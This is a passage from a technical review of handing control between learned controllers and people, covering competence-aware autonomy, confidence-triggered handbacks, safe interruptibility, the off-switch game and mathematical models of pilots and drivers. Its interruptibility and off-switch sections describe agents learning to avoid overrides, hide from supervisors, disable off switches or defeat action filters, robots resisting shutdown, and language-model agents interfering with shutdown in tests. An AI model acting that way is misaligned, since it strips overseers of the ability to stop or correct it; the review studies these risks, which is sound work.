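Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, let a robot learn a level of autonomy for each action in each situation. There are four levels:

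- no autonomy: a person performs the action
- verified autonomy: the robot needs approval before it acts
- supervised autonomy: the robot acts while a person watches and can override it
- unsupervised autonomy: the robot acts alone

The robot records whether the person approves or refuses an action and whether they override it, and uses this to predict how they will respond next time. It then picks the permitted level with the lowest expected penalty, which includes the person's effort. If approval carries a penalty of 3 units, and supervision carries 1 unit plus 10 for each override, supervision has the lower expected penalty once the robot predicts overrides less than 20% of the time. The robot must get permission before trying a level it isn't yet allowed to use, a safeguard that Basich and colleagues call "gated exploration".

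A simulated campus delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors. On its first trip, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. After 150 trips and about 275 pieces of feedback, it did 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5% to a person. A simulated car that had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle ended up doing the whole manoeuvre unsupervised after fewer than 60 pieces of feedback.

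"Competence" here means the optimal level of autonomy given how the person responds. Basich and colleagues stress that it does not measure the robot's underlying ability. A supervisor who underrates the robot will hold it back. An inattentive supervisor has the opposite effect, because the robot treats the lack of an override as a good sign. The low override propensity discussed in the previous section would then give the robot more autonomy, whether or not its ability justified it.

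The supervisor may also respond to something the robot cannot perceive. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but not pull them, and cannot tell which doors need pulling. Correct approvals and refusals then look random to the robot, and it settles on a low level of autonomy, which is inefficient but safe. A change in the robot itself is more worrying, because their proof that it eventually finds the right level assumes that its abilities stay fixed. At the unsupervised level nobody is there to override the robot, so if a software update makes it worse at crossing roads, no feedback will reveal the problem.

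### Should the person or the controller start the handback?

*Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy* (Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues, 2023) compared handbacks started by a robot with handbacks started by a person. A simulated four-legged robot had to find a tennis ball in a maze and avoid a trap. The researchers trained its policy with reinforcement learning and stopped early so that only 91.8% of its actions were correct, meaning they led to the ball within 30 moves.

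They tried four measures of confidence on 200 such policies. The best one compared the current estimate of an action's value with the upper range of its last 20 estimates, so a value that was still changing indicated low confidence. The robot asked to hand back control in the 15% of states where confidence was lowest. This flagged 82.7% of the wrong actions, against 67.3% for the next best measure, and did not flag 90.9% of the correct ones. But wrong actions were rare, so more than half of the flagged states were false alarms.

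Crockett and colleagues also report a combined accuracy score (F1) of 94.4%. As they define it, a robot scores well mainly by leaving correct actions alone. A robot that never asked for help would score about 95.7%, so the 82.7% detection rate is more informative.

Seven people then supervised the robot while playing a card-matching game. Each played two rounds of two minutes. In one, they had to notice trouble themselves and press a key to take over. In the other, the robot stopped and beeped when its confidence was low.

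| Measure | Robot starts the handback | Person starts the handback | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis balls found | 24.00 | 19.29 | 0.009 |
| Usability, 0–100 | 79.05 | 63.21 | 0.047 |
| Workload, 0–100 (lower is better) | 47.61 | 60.47 | 0.064 |
| Card pairs matched | 19.14 | 16.86 | not significant |

All seven said the round in which they had to start the handbacks took more mental effort. The statistics are shaky, though. The usability result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level with two-tailed tests, which allow for an effect in either direction. Crockett and colleagues also call the study between-subjects although everyone played both rounds, and the degrees of freedom they report fit neither a between-subjects nor a within-subjects design.

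The robot that started handbacks also had an alarm and waited for an answer, while the other robot did neither. The study therefore supports alerting a busy person rather than expecting them to keep checking a second screen. To find out how much the confidence measure contributed, the researchers would need to compare it with a simpler trigger for the alarm, such as the robot no longer making progress.

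### Does confidence fall before a failure?

All these methods rely on some internal estimate getting worse before the controller fails. The maze experiment supports this for a policy tested in the maze where it trained. Even there, results varied across the four measures, one of which caught only 28.9% of wrong actions.

Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to make such robots ask for help. Karli and colleagues (2025) have the robot request a one-step correction when the entropy of its output is high. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. Two equally likely movements give an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 99% to 1% gives about 0.08 bits. Mullen and Manocha (2025) also take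 into account which actions the objects in the scene allow, to avoid needless requests. Kim and colleagues still consider handbacks triggered by uncertainty to be immature.

High entropy does not always mean danger. A robot that could pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right may give each option a probability of 50%. One of the maze measures had this problem because it compared the values of the two best actions and gave low confidence when both were good.

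Low entropy does not guarantee safety either, because the controller may be poorly calibrated. A controller is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so when it reports a 5% risk of failure, failure follows about 5% of the time. In the first handback example, a person should take over when the risk exceeds 15%. If the controller reports 5% when the true risk is 25%, it keeps control at an expected loss of 25, although a handback would mean a loss of 15.

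To hand back control at the right time, a controller needs risk estimates that separate dangerous situations from safe ones, as well as being calibrated. If 95% of driving is on clear road with a 1% risk of failure and 5% is through roadworks with a 40% risk, the average risk is about 3%. A controller that reports 3% everywhere is calibrated over the whole journey, but it never asks for help at the roadworks.

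Calibration can fail on inputs unlike the training data, because designers train and check the network on data from familiar conditions. If the network's only options are "lane marking" and "road surface", its probabilities must add up to 1 even when the camera shows neither. It could confidently label the tar seam in the earlier example "lane marking" because the seam looks more like a marking than bare road. Comparing several networks helps only if they disagree, and networks trained on the same demonstrations may make the same mistake.

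Hoque and colleagues accept this limit. They advise trusting the risk estimate only near the states it was trained on, so ThriftyDAgger also tests whether a state is novel. Without the novelty test, the robot failed in 8 of 20 runs, although a person was available whenever it requested help.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Kim and colleagues discuss, can set an alarm threshold with a known limit on the false alarm rate. A designer might collect warning scores from 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest score. Another successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, and it no longer holds if the lighting, the objects or the software change. A runtime monitor that checks speed or position directly avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on the network's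 estimate.

### Why the learning rule matters

A controller that keeps learning while people override it may learn from the overrides. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the danger with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for the outdoor job falls from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

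Whether this happens depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Two common reinforcement learning rules estimate the value of an action from the reward r and the value Q of what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ·(the highest Q of any action in the next situation)

Sarsa: r + γ·(the Q of the action actually taken next)

Suppose that later rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), that outside the warehouse "carry the box" is worth 1 and "stop" is worth 0, and that a person forces "stop" half the time. Q-learning values going outside at 1 because it always uses the value of the best available action. Sarsa values it at 0.5 because it averages over the actions actually taken. If staying indoors is worth 0.6, only the Sarsa robot learns to avoid going outside, where people stop it.

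The software has to record the interruption as a different action by the robot. If it recorded the interruption as a possible result of "carry the box", Q-learning would also lower its estimate of that action's value. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an override as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under standard conditions and report that a modified form of Sarsa has it too.

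Their proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, so early in training the stop button must sometimes have no effect. Under one schedule they give, with its constant set to 1, the button works half the time after four visits to a situation and 90% of the time after a hundred. A stop button this unreliable may be tolerable in a simulator, but hardly in a car.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to other learning rules and other kinds of intervention. They distinguish two ways an agent can avoid being overridden. It can steer towards situations where overrides are less likely, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling the off switch, or it can adapt its own policy so that the supervisor finds nothing to object to. Q-learning encourages neither, Sarsa can encourage the first, and methods that try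 out whole policies and keep whichever earns the most reward, such as evolution strategies, can encourage both. They also mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. An agent that learns as though its chosen actions always take effect will not learn to protect a motor that it keeps damaging. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly, so the agent has nothing to learn from being stopped. In practice, a driver often overrides a controller because it is doing something wrong. ThriftyDAgger uses this information by adding the person's commands to the demonstrations the robot copies, so the robot learns what to do instead. The robot loses no reward when it is overridden, so it has none to recover by avoiding the person.

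### The off-switch game

An agent that plans ahead might resist an override even if it has never experienced one, because it may predict that being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such an agent would leave its off switch enabled. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person veto it.

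Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The other options are worth:

act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

propose it to a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The veto adds 4 because it removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is perfectly rational and the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, the robot does strictly better by leaving the decision to the person. The robot has no reason to defer if it treats the off switch as a random event, because then a veto carries no information about what the person wants.

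People do err. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, proposing the action is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This exceeds 2 only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot estimates a probability p of at least one half that the action is good, deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p. The robot should therefore defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

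### Objections and replies

The condition on e means that the robot should sometimes refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Milli and colleagues, who similarly conclude that when people are imperfect, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every instruction. The difficulty is that the robot estimates the person's error rate as well as its own.

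Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error with a formula in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. In one setting, a person errs 27% of the time when 10 units are at stake and less than 1% of the time when 50 are. This favours deferring to the person in serious cases. The formula may not fit handbacks at short notice, because the cases with the highest stakes can also leave the least time to think.

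Overconfidence is a more direct threat. Suppose the true probability of a good action is still 0.6, but the robot believes it is 0.95. If the person errs 10% of the time, deferring would yield 5. But the robot calculates that a person who errs more than 5% of the time isn't worth consulting, so it acts at once and gets 2. The safety argument therefore depends on calibration, as the learned handback rules do. Making the robot doubt everything wouldn't solve this, because a robot that is too uncertain becomes ineffective. In the model, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and the loss from excessive doubt grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

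Private information can undermine deference even when the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the robot and the person different information and finds that the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown. For example, a car that detects ice might resist being overridden because it expects a driver who doesn't know about the ice to cancel a justified slowdown. More communication, such as warning the driver, never lowers the best achievable result in this model, but limited communication can make the robot defer less often. A designer who wants reliable deference may therefore have to give up some performance.

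Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the person in their game is the robot's only source of information about what is good, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects to the setup of an earlier reformulation of the game because the robot never learns the person's preferences. It proposes a model in which people have limited rationality and their behaviour acts as a signal.

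One alternative is to train deference directly instead of relying on the agent's uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* attributes to Christiano the argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make acceptance of correction a stable trait. Whether training achieves this is an empirical question, and a form of the calibration problem remains, because a trait learned in familiar situations may not carry over to new ones.

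Engineers can also keep the override out of the controller's reach. The game assumes that the robot can bypass the person, but a lane-following policy that outputs only a steering angle cannot disconnect the driver's override. An agent that can run commands on the computer hosting it has many more ways to interfere with an override. In tests of language-model agents, some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task and others complied, depending partly on the wording of their instructions.

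## Mathematical models of pilots and drivers

After a handback, the person becomes the controller, and the stability of the feedback loop depends on how quickly and strongly that person responds to errors. Engineers have measured such responses since the Second World War, when Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, studied people aiming a power-driven gun. They use these measurements to build human operator models, which are equations that relate what a person perceives to how they move the controls.

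McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote two researchers who thought before the war that a mathematical treatment of pilot behavior was "almost impossible", because pilots change their methods from one aircraft to the next. The best-known model since then is based on this adaptability.

### Recording a person at the controls

In the standard experiment, a person uses a stick to keep a marker on a fixed line. An irregular signal keeps pushing the marker away, and the screen shows only the error, the distance between the marker and the line. Researchers call this a compensatory task because the person can correct errors only after they appear. The stick controls the marker through a simulated machine, called the controlled element, which might respond like an aircraft rolling or a car changing its heading.

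The irregular signal is often a sum of sine waves, so the researchers can examine one frequency at a time. They measure frequency in radians per second (rad/s), where 6.28 rad/s is one cycle per second. The person's gain at each frequency is the size of the stick movement divided by the size of the error. The phase is how far the movement lags behind the error, expressed as an angle, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. A delay of 0.2 seconds causes a lag of 11 degrees at 1 rad/s but 46 degrees at 4 rad/s, so the same delay matters more when the error changes quickly. A transfer function is a formula that gives the gain and phase at every frequency, and researchers fit its constants to the measurements.

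The remnant is the part of the operator's stick movement that a linear model leaves unexplained. If the signal contains ten sine waves, a perfectly linear operator moves the stick only at those ten frequencies, but real people also move it at others. The remnant can come from noise in the person's movements, changes in how they respond during the run, or responses that are not proportional to the error.

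The remnant, the part of a person's control input that a linear model doesn't explain, can contain skilled behaviour as well as noise. When a machine keeps accelerating for as long as the stick is held over, people tend to make short pulses to either side, and their stick positions cluster around two values. A linear model averages over these pulses. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (Ivancevic and Jovanovic, 2009) describes an earlier experiment with sluggish machines in which a stick that switched between fixed outputs improved performance by up to 50%.

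The method also needs a strong signal that pushes the marker. Without one, the error is just the machine's response to the stick with the sign reversed, so comparing stick and error gives the inverse of the machine's formula and no information about the person. McRuer and Krendel call this perhaps the most common pitfall in such measurements. For the same reason, a recording of someone driving along a calm, straight road contains little information about how that driver corrects errors.

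### The crossover model

In these formulas, dividing by s means adding a quantity up over time, and multiplying by s means taking its rate of change. A machine described by K/s moves the marker at a steady speed while the stick is held over, and one described by K/s² makes the marker accelerate. McRuer and Krendel show recordings for several machines and estimate the person's delay by sliding one trace along another until they match.

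| Machine | Effect of holding the stick over | How the person moves the stick | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | The marker moves to a new position and stays there | In proportion to the accumulated error | 0.18 s |
| K/s | The marker moves at a steady speed | In proportion to the error | 0.14 s |
| K/(s(s + 3)) | The marker picks up speed, then moves steadily | In proportion to a mix of the error and its rate of change | 0.16 s |
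| K/s² | The marker accelerates | In proportion to the error's rate of change | 0.43 s |
| K/(s − 2) | The marker runs away ever faster | In proportion to the error | 0.07 s |

The person behaves differently with each machine, but the combination of person and machine hardly changes. McRuer's crossover model expresses this as:

Y_p·Y_c ≈ ω_c·e^(−τs)/s

Y_p is the person's transfer function and Y_c is the machine's. The right-hand side is an integrator, which adds up its input over time, with a delay of τ seconds. The crossover frequency ω_c is the frequency at which person and machine together have a gain of 1. The person corrects errors that vary much more slowly than this almost completely, and has little effect on errors that vary much faster. The formula is accurate only near the crossover frequency, but behavior there determines whether the loop is stable.

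Dividing both sides by Y_c shows how the person adjusts. If the machine becomes twice as sensitive, the person moves the stick half as far. If the machine integrates twice, as K/s² does, the person has to cancel one integration by reacting to the error's rate of change.

The lane-following car behaves like both kinds of machine. A fixed steering angle turns the car at a steady rate, so its heading responds like K/s. The same angle produces a sideways acceleration, so its sideways position responds like K/s². McRuer and Krendel therefore class lane keeping as K/s² when the driver has only lane markers and little view ahead. The task is easier for a driver who can also see which way the car is pointing.

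Reacting to the rate of change takes extra time. In measurements with a signal containing frequencies up to 2.5 rad/s, the delay was 0.18 seconds for K/s and 0.33 seconds for K/s², while the crossover frequency was 4.75 rad/s for K/s and 3.25 rad/s for K/s². People thus responded more slowly with K/s², the harder machine to control, and still came closer to instability. The recordings with K/s² show a nearly periodic wobble that is absent from the signal.

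The crossover frequency also depends on how fast the signal varies. Tohidi and Yildiz (2020), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, fitted curves to earlier measurements, and their curves give these crossover frequencies:

| Machine | Signal up to 1.5 rad/s | Signal up to 2.5 rad/s | Signal up to 4 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 5.1 rad/s | 5.5 rad/s | 6.3 rad/s |
| K/s | 4.5 rad/s | 4.7 rad/s | 4.9 rad/s |
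| K/s² | 3.2 rad/s | 3.2 rad/s | 1.7 rad/s |

People respond a little faster to faster signals when they control K or K/s systems. With K/s², the crossover frequency falls by almost half for the fastest signal, apparently because people stop trying to follow its quickest movements.

McRuer and Krendel list 19 sets of experiments supporting the model, on machines ranging from a simulated tank turret to aircraft. Three of the sets included tests in flight, and investigators who repeated each other's conditions got similar curves. But McRuer and Krendel also say that such experiments generally use few people and few runs. In the first table, the delay for K comes from a relatively untrained non-pilot, and the other delays all come from one professional instructor pilot. Participants normally practise until their performance stops improving, and their crossover frequency rises as they practise.

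### When automation adds a delay

The crossover model can show what happens when automation makes the controls respond later. An integrator lags 90 degrees behind its input, and the delay adds to this. If the total lag at the crossover frequency reaches 180 degrees, a correction for an error on the left arrives when the marker is already on the right and pushes it further right. The oscillation then keeps itself going. The phase margin is the distance from this point:

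phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω_c × τ

Suppose a person controls a vehicle at a crossover frequency of 4 rad/s with a delay of 0.2 seconds. Software between the controls and the vehicle, such as a command-smoothing filter, adds another 0.15 seconds.

| Situation | Total delay | Crossover frequency | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the automation is added | 0.20 s | 4.0 rad/s | 44° |
| Automation added, person responds as before | 0.35 s | 4.0 rad/s | 10° |
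| Automation added, person has slowed down | 0.35 s | 2.3 rad/s | 44° |

A margin of 10 degrees leaves little room for stronger corrections. With the longer delay, a person who corrects 12% more strongly sets off a growing oscillation at about 4.5 rad/s. Without the added delay, they could nearly double the strength of their corrections before this happened. Tohidi and Yildiz point out that people tend to respond more strongly when a task demands more attention, which can lead to pilot-induced oscillation. A sudden handback is likely to demand more attention.

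Slowing down restores the margin but makes control less accurate. McRuer and Krendel derive an approximation for a signal with equal power at all frequencies up to ω_i and none above:

(error/signal)² ≈ (1/3) × (ω_i/ω_c)²

Both quantities on the left are root-mean-square values, a kind of average size. For a signal with frequencies up to 1 rad/s, the error is about 14% of the signal at a crossover frequency of 4 rad/s and about 25% at 2.3 rad/s. If the signal would push the vehicle 40 centimetres off its path without correction, the remaining error is about 6 centimetres at the higher crossover frequency and about 10 at the lower one. The approximation leaves out the remnant, which adds to the error in both cases.

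The calculation compares a person before and after they have adapted. It does not estimate how long adapting takes, which matters most when the machine changes suddenly.

### Optimal control and structural models

The crossover model was made for one error and one control. A pilot on a landing approach watches several instruments and has to balance accuracy against effort. The optimal control model, published by Kleinman, Baron and Levison in 1970, handles such tasks by assuming that a trained person does as well as human limits allow. The person minimises the long-run average of a cost, which Ivancevic and Jovanovic give in this form (simplified here to one display and one control):

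q·y² + r·u² + g·u̇²

Here y is the displayed error, u is how far the person moves the control, and u̇ is how fast they move it. The weights q, r and g set how much each one matters. A large g describes someone who avoids abrupt movements.

To calculate the person's response, the model first delays everything the person sees and adds noise to it. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a prediction, then estimates the machine's state at the moment the delayed picture shows. From that estimate, the model predicts the machine's present state. It then chooses the command with the lowest expected penalty and passes it through a lag that represents the muscles.

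This gives the remnant a source, since noise in perception causes unexplained movement of the control. An engineer can also represent an extra instrument by adding a measurement, or divided attention by adding noise, without a new adjustment rule for each case. Early comparisons with measurements used the same idealised machines as the crossover model, and some averaged results over only three people.

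In their review of the field, *Manual Control Cybernetics*, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) object that optimal control models, though flexible, have too many parameters for experiments to validate. Doubling all three weights, for example, leaves the best response the same. Noisier perception and a greater reluctance to move the control can also both make a person look cautious, so a recording may not reveal which was responsible.

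Hess's *Structural Model of the Adaptive Human Pilot* (1980) instead represents the signals inside the person. His main addition is feedback from the hand. A pilot feels how the stick moves and knows from experience roughly how fast the aircraft will respond. This supplies the rate information needed to control a machine like K/s², so the pilot does not have to judge it from the screen alone. Hess matched the model to tracking data for five controlled elements and one condition in which the display was harder to see. The match shows that feedback from the hand could produce the measured behaviour, but other internal arrangements might too.

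A close fit can even come with impossible values. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Fractional Order Modeling of Human Operator Behavior with Second Order Controlled Plant*, fitted three formulas to a published tracking record for the machine K/(s(s + 3)). One was the general formula for a human operator:

Y_p = e^(−Ls) · K_p · (1 + T_L·s) / [(1 + T_N·s) · (1 + T_I·s)]

T_L sets how strongly the person reacts to the error's rate of change, T_I sets how much they smooth their response, T_N is the muscle lag, and L is the reaction delay. Huang and colleagues compared this model with a simpler formula, K_p·(s + 3)·e^(−Ls), and with their own model, in which the response is partway between proportional to the error and proportional to its rate of change.

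| Formula | Constants fitted | Fitting error | Fitted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 0.0024 | 0.006 s |
| Simpler | 2 | 0.0018 | 0.014 s |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 | 0.0012 | 0.117 s |

They conclude that their formula describes human operators best. But the general formula reduces to the simpler one as T_I and T_N approach zero, so it should fit at least as well. Their search evidently stopped before it found the best values. The delays in the first two rows are also far too short for a human reaction, and the original analysis of the record put the delay at about 0.16 seconds. An engineer who trusted the fitted constants would conclude that this person reacts almost instantly.

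### Limits of the tracking experiments

Mulder and colleagues write that their field can model "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule". The exception is the compensatory task, in which the person sees only the present error. For this task, they accept the crossover model and more detailed versions of it as general models that predict how a well-trained person will adapt. They know of no equivalent model for people who can see where the target is going.

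Models of pilots and drivers describe three stages of skill. In compensatory control, the person reacts to the error alone. In pursuit control, the person sees the target and the vehicle separately and can respond to the target's movement before an error develops. In precognitive control, the person knows the manoeuvre well enough to carry it out for a while without relying on feedback, as an experienced driver might in a routine lane change. Mulder and colleagues consider much of the evidence for precognitive control thin, because unusually good feedback control could explain many of the same results.

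Pursuit control is hard to measure because the error is the target's position minus the vehicle's. Any two of these determine the third, so researchers cannot use the data to separate a person's responses to all three. Different models therefore assume that the person responds to different pairs.

The usual methods are also limited because they treat the person as unchanging. They average over a long recording of someone who has finished learning, which hides how that person adapts. Mulder and colleagues think the ability to adapt is often the only reason to keep a person in the loop of a highly automated system.

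Their review gives one reason to think the crossover model might suit emergencies better than ordinary driving. People under stress may fall back on compensatory control even when they can see more than the error. A driver startled by a handback may therefore behave more like a participant in a tracking experiment than a relaxed driver would. This is a conjecture, since the tracking experiments did not include handbacks.

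Drivers respond to forces on the steering wheel as well as to what they see. When a gust or a rut twists the wheel, the driver's reflexes and arm stiffness resist the movement before the driver can see the car's path change. People can also stiffen or relax their arms to suit the task. A model fitted to people using a stick that transmits no forces from the vehicle leaves out these responses, so it may not describe a driver who shares a steering wheel with a motor. *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction* (Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna, 2022) surveys ways to estimate human models for this kind of physical interaction.

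### Steering by the road ahead

A driver normally sees a bend before reaching it. Mulder and colleagues describe a model of how people use this preview, based on experiments in which people tracked a target and saw either only its current position or also the next second of its path. The researchers measured people's responses to the target and to the machine separately, without assuming what form either response would take.

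In the resulting model, the person mainly follows a far point, where the target will be in about 0.6 to 2 seconds. They smooth the path at that point, compare it with the machine's current position and correct the difference. Some people also respond to a near point, 0.1 to 0.9 seconds ahead, which helps them follow quick movements of the target. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the far point would be 18 to 60 metres down the road, but the participants were tracking a line on a screen. Mulder and colleagues describe the model's extension to driving as work in progress.

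Preview only partly makes up for the delay in the worked example. A driver who looks a second ahead can start turning 0.35 seconds early and enter a bend on time. But the driver can't see a gust of wind coming, and has to wait for the car to move before correcting it through the same delayed loop. The phase margin of that loop is still 10 degrees if the driver corrects errors as strongly as before.

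Salvucci and Gray (2004) proposed a model made specifically for driving in *A Two-Point Visual Control Model of Steering*. The driver uses a near point in the middle of the lane just ahead of the car and a far point, which may be the end of a straight road, the inside edge of a bend or the car in front. The only information the model needs is the direction in which the driver sees each point:

φ̇ = k_f·θ̇_f + k_n·θ̇_n + k_I·θ_n

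The left-hand side is how fast the driver turns the steering wheel. The angles θ_f and θ_n are the directions to the far and near points, a dot means the rate of change, and the k's are constants.

Suppose the car is parallel to a straight lane but too far to the right. The near point lies to the left of straight ahead. The directions to the near and far points are not changing much, so the last term dominates and the driver steers left. As the car swings left, both points appear to drift right, and the first two terms reduce some of the steering before the car overshoots. At the start of a left-hand bend, the far point moves left first, so the driver begins to turn while the near point is still centred.

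Salvucci and Gray's model needs the near point to keep the car in the middle of the lane, whereas the preview model's near response was an optional addition for quick movements in the tracking experiments.

Salvucci and Gray ran their model in a simulated driving environment and compared it with people in driving simulators. The model reproduced how people steer through bends when part of the road is hidden, recover after drifting sideways and change lanes. It could also represent differences between drivers by using different constants. These tests cover more of real driving than following a marker on a screen does, but they still concern people who are already steering and looking at the road. A driver who has just looked up from a phone has not been watching either of the model's two points, and so cannot yet judge how they are moving.

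### Braking as accumulated evidence

Drivers steer continuously but have to decide when to start braking. The simplest model of this decision gives each driver a reaction time, as regulations do when they define a reference driver. But measured reaction times depend heavily on the situation. Markkula and colleagues explain this by supposing that drivers accumulate evidence of danger and brake when the total reaches a threshold.

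The main evidence is looming, the growth of the image of the vehicle ahead. Its relative rate of growth is roughly the closing speed divided by the distance. In simplified form, the evidence A changes as follows:

dA/dt = k·looming + other evidence − m + noise

Other evidence might be the brake lights of the car in front. The constant m prevents weak signals from adding up to a false alarm, and the noise makes the same driver brake earlier on some occasions than on others.

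This invented example uses k = 2 and a threshold of 1, and considers only looming. A car closes on a slower vehicle at 10 metres per second.

| Driver starts watching at | Time until braking starts | Distance left | Braking needed to avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 2.0 s | 30 metres | 1.6 m/s² |
| 25 metres | 1.0 s | 15 metres | 3.3 m/s² |

The driver who looks up late reacts twice as fast, because the evidence comes in faster, but still has to brake twice as hard. A model with a fixed reaction time would miss the faster reaction. A model in which drivers brake as soon as looming passes a set level would also be inaccurate, because looming may already be above that level when a distracted driver looks up, and the model would then predict immediate braking.

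In *A Farewell to Brake Reaction Times?* (2016), Markkula, Engström and colleagues analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes in real traffic, involving cars, heavy trucks and buses. Drivers typically started to brake less than a second after looming reached certain levels, and they reacted faster and increased their braking more quickly when the situation was more urgent. Evidence accumulation could explain this pattern, but the study did not test it against every alternative. The recordings also include only events that became dangerous, so they leave out drivers who braked early and comfortably.

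*Using Perceptual Cues for Brake Response to a Lead Vehicle* (2018), a simulator study by Xue, Markkula and colleagues, compared the explanations more directly. Each participant drove through nine scenarios in which the vehicle ahead slowed down. Models that accumulated evidence matched the spread of braking times better than models with a simple looming threshold, and they fitted better still when brake lights counted as evidence.

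Both studies looked at a driver following another vehicle, where the danger grows visibly in one place. If a policy follows old lane markings into a closed lane, the driver may see no looming until the car is close to the barriers. The braking model also assumes the driver is ready to brake, so it leaves out the time needed to put down a phone, find the pedal or work out whether the automation is still in control.

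## What the operator models support for learned controllers, and what they do not

The models are most useful for predicting whether a person and a controller will oscillate together. They can't predict whether somebody will notice that a controller has gone wrong, because the people in these experiments were already steering or watching the road.

### Oscillation between a person and a controller

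A pilot-induced oscillation is an unstable swinging of the aircraft that the pilot's corrections accidentally cause. In *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, Hanson, Miller and colleagues define it as a condition in which the pilot's inputs are 180 degrees out of phase with the error the pilot is trying to correct. In the crossover model, this happens when the phase margin falls to zero.

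Researchers can produce such oscillations on purpose. *Neural mechanisms underlying catastrophic failure in human-machine interaction during aerial navigation* (2016) describes a task in which pilots follow a complicated flight path while the experimenters gradually reduce the permitted error. The smaller tolerance probably makes the pilots more aroused and engaged until they lose control. This fits the crossover model, in which stronger corrections reduce the phase margin.

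The danger increases when the software also changes its own behaviour. An adaptive controller adjusts its constants as it runs, usually to make the vehicle respond like a reference model, which is a formula for the desired response. Hanson and colleagues point out that a pilot and an adaptive controller may both respond to the same tracking error by raising their gain. Suppose the controller's gain multiplies the effect of commands from the person in the previous section, who has a crossover frequency of 4 rad/s and a delay of 0.2 seconds.

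| Person's corrections | Controller's gain | Combined increase | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | None | 44° |
| 40% stronger | As before | 40% | 26° |
| As before | 50% higher | 50% | 21° |
| 40% stronger | 50% higher | 110% | −6° |

Either change alone leaves the loop stable, but together they start a growing oscillation. The oscillation increases the tracking error, which gives both parties a reason to raise their gain again.

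Hanson and colleagues tested a controller designed for a NASA rocket. To limit this effect, the controller keeps its gain between 0.5 and 2, lowers the gain when it detects unwanted vibration, and otherwise lets it drift back to 1. Two NASA research pilots flew the controller in an F/A-18 fighter whose software imitated the rocket's response.

One pilot reported growing oscillations on his first run with the adaptive part switched off, and rated that configuration 5 on a scale where higher numbers are worse. Later in the flight he rated it 3, having stopped correcting the error and instead held a steady pitch rate, which he called "almost an open-loop task". The same pilot can therefore get either result from an unchanged controller, depending on how he chooses to fly. The crossover model covers only a pilot who keeps correcting the error.

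#### When only the machine adapts

The simplest analysis assumes that the person's way of responding does not change. In *Stability Analysis of Human–Adaptive Controller Interactions*, Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues derive a stability limit for an adaptive controller and a person whose response is linear and delayed. The loop is guaranteed to be stable if the constants of the human model and the reference model satisfy this limit.

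An adaptive controller that works well makes the vehicle behave like the reference model, so the person is in effect controlling the reference model. Suppose the person above was used to a vehicle that responded at once, and the reference model adds a lag of 0.25 seconds. If the person keeps responding as before, the phase margin falls from 44 to 16 degrees. A designer who chooses a sluggish reference model can therefore cause an oscillation, even if the controller follows the model perfectly.

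#### When the person adapts

Tohidi and Yildiz made the opposite simplification in their adaptive pilot model of 2020. The machine has a simple linear formula that may change, and the simulated person adapts to it. The model compares the vehicle's motion x with the motion that the crossover model would produce, and calls the difference e. It then adjusts each of the person's gains, θ, by a rule that for one variable has this form:

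θ̇ = −c·e(t)·x(t − τ)

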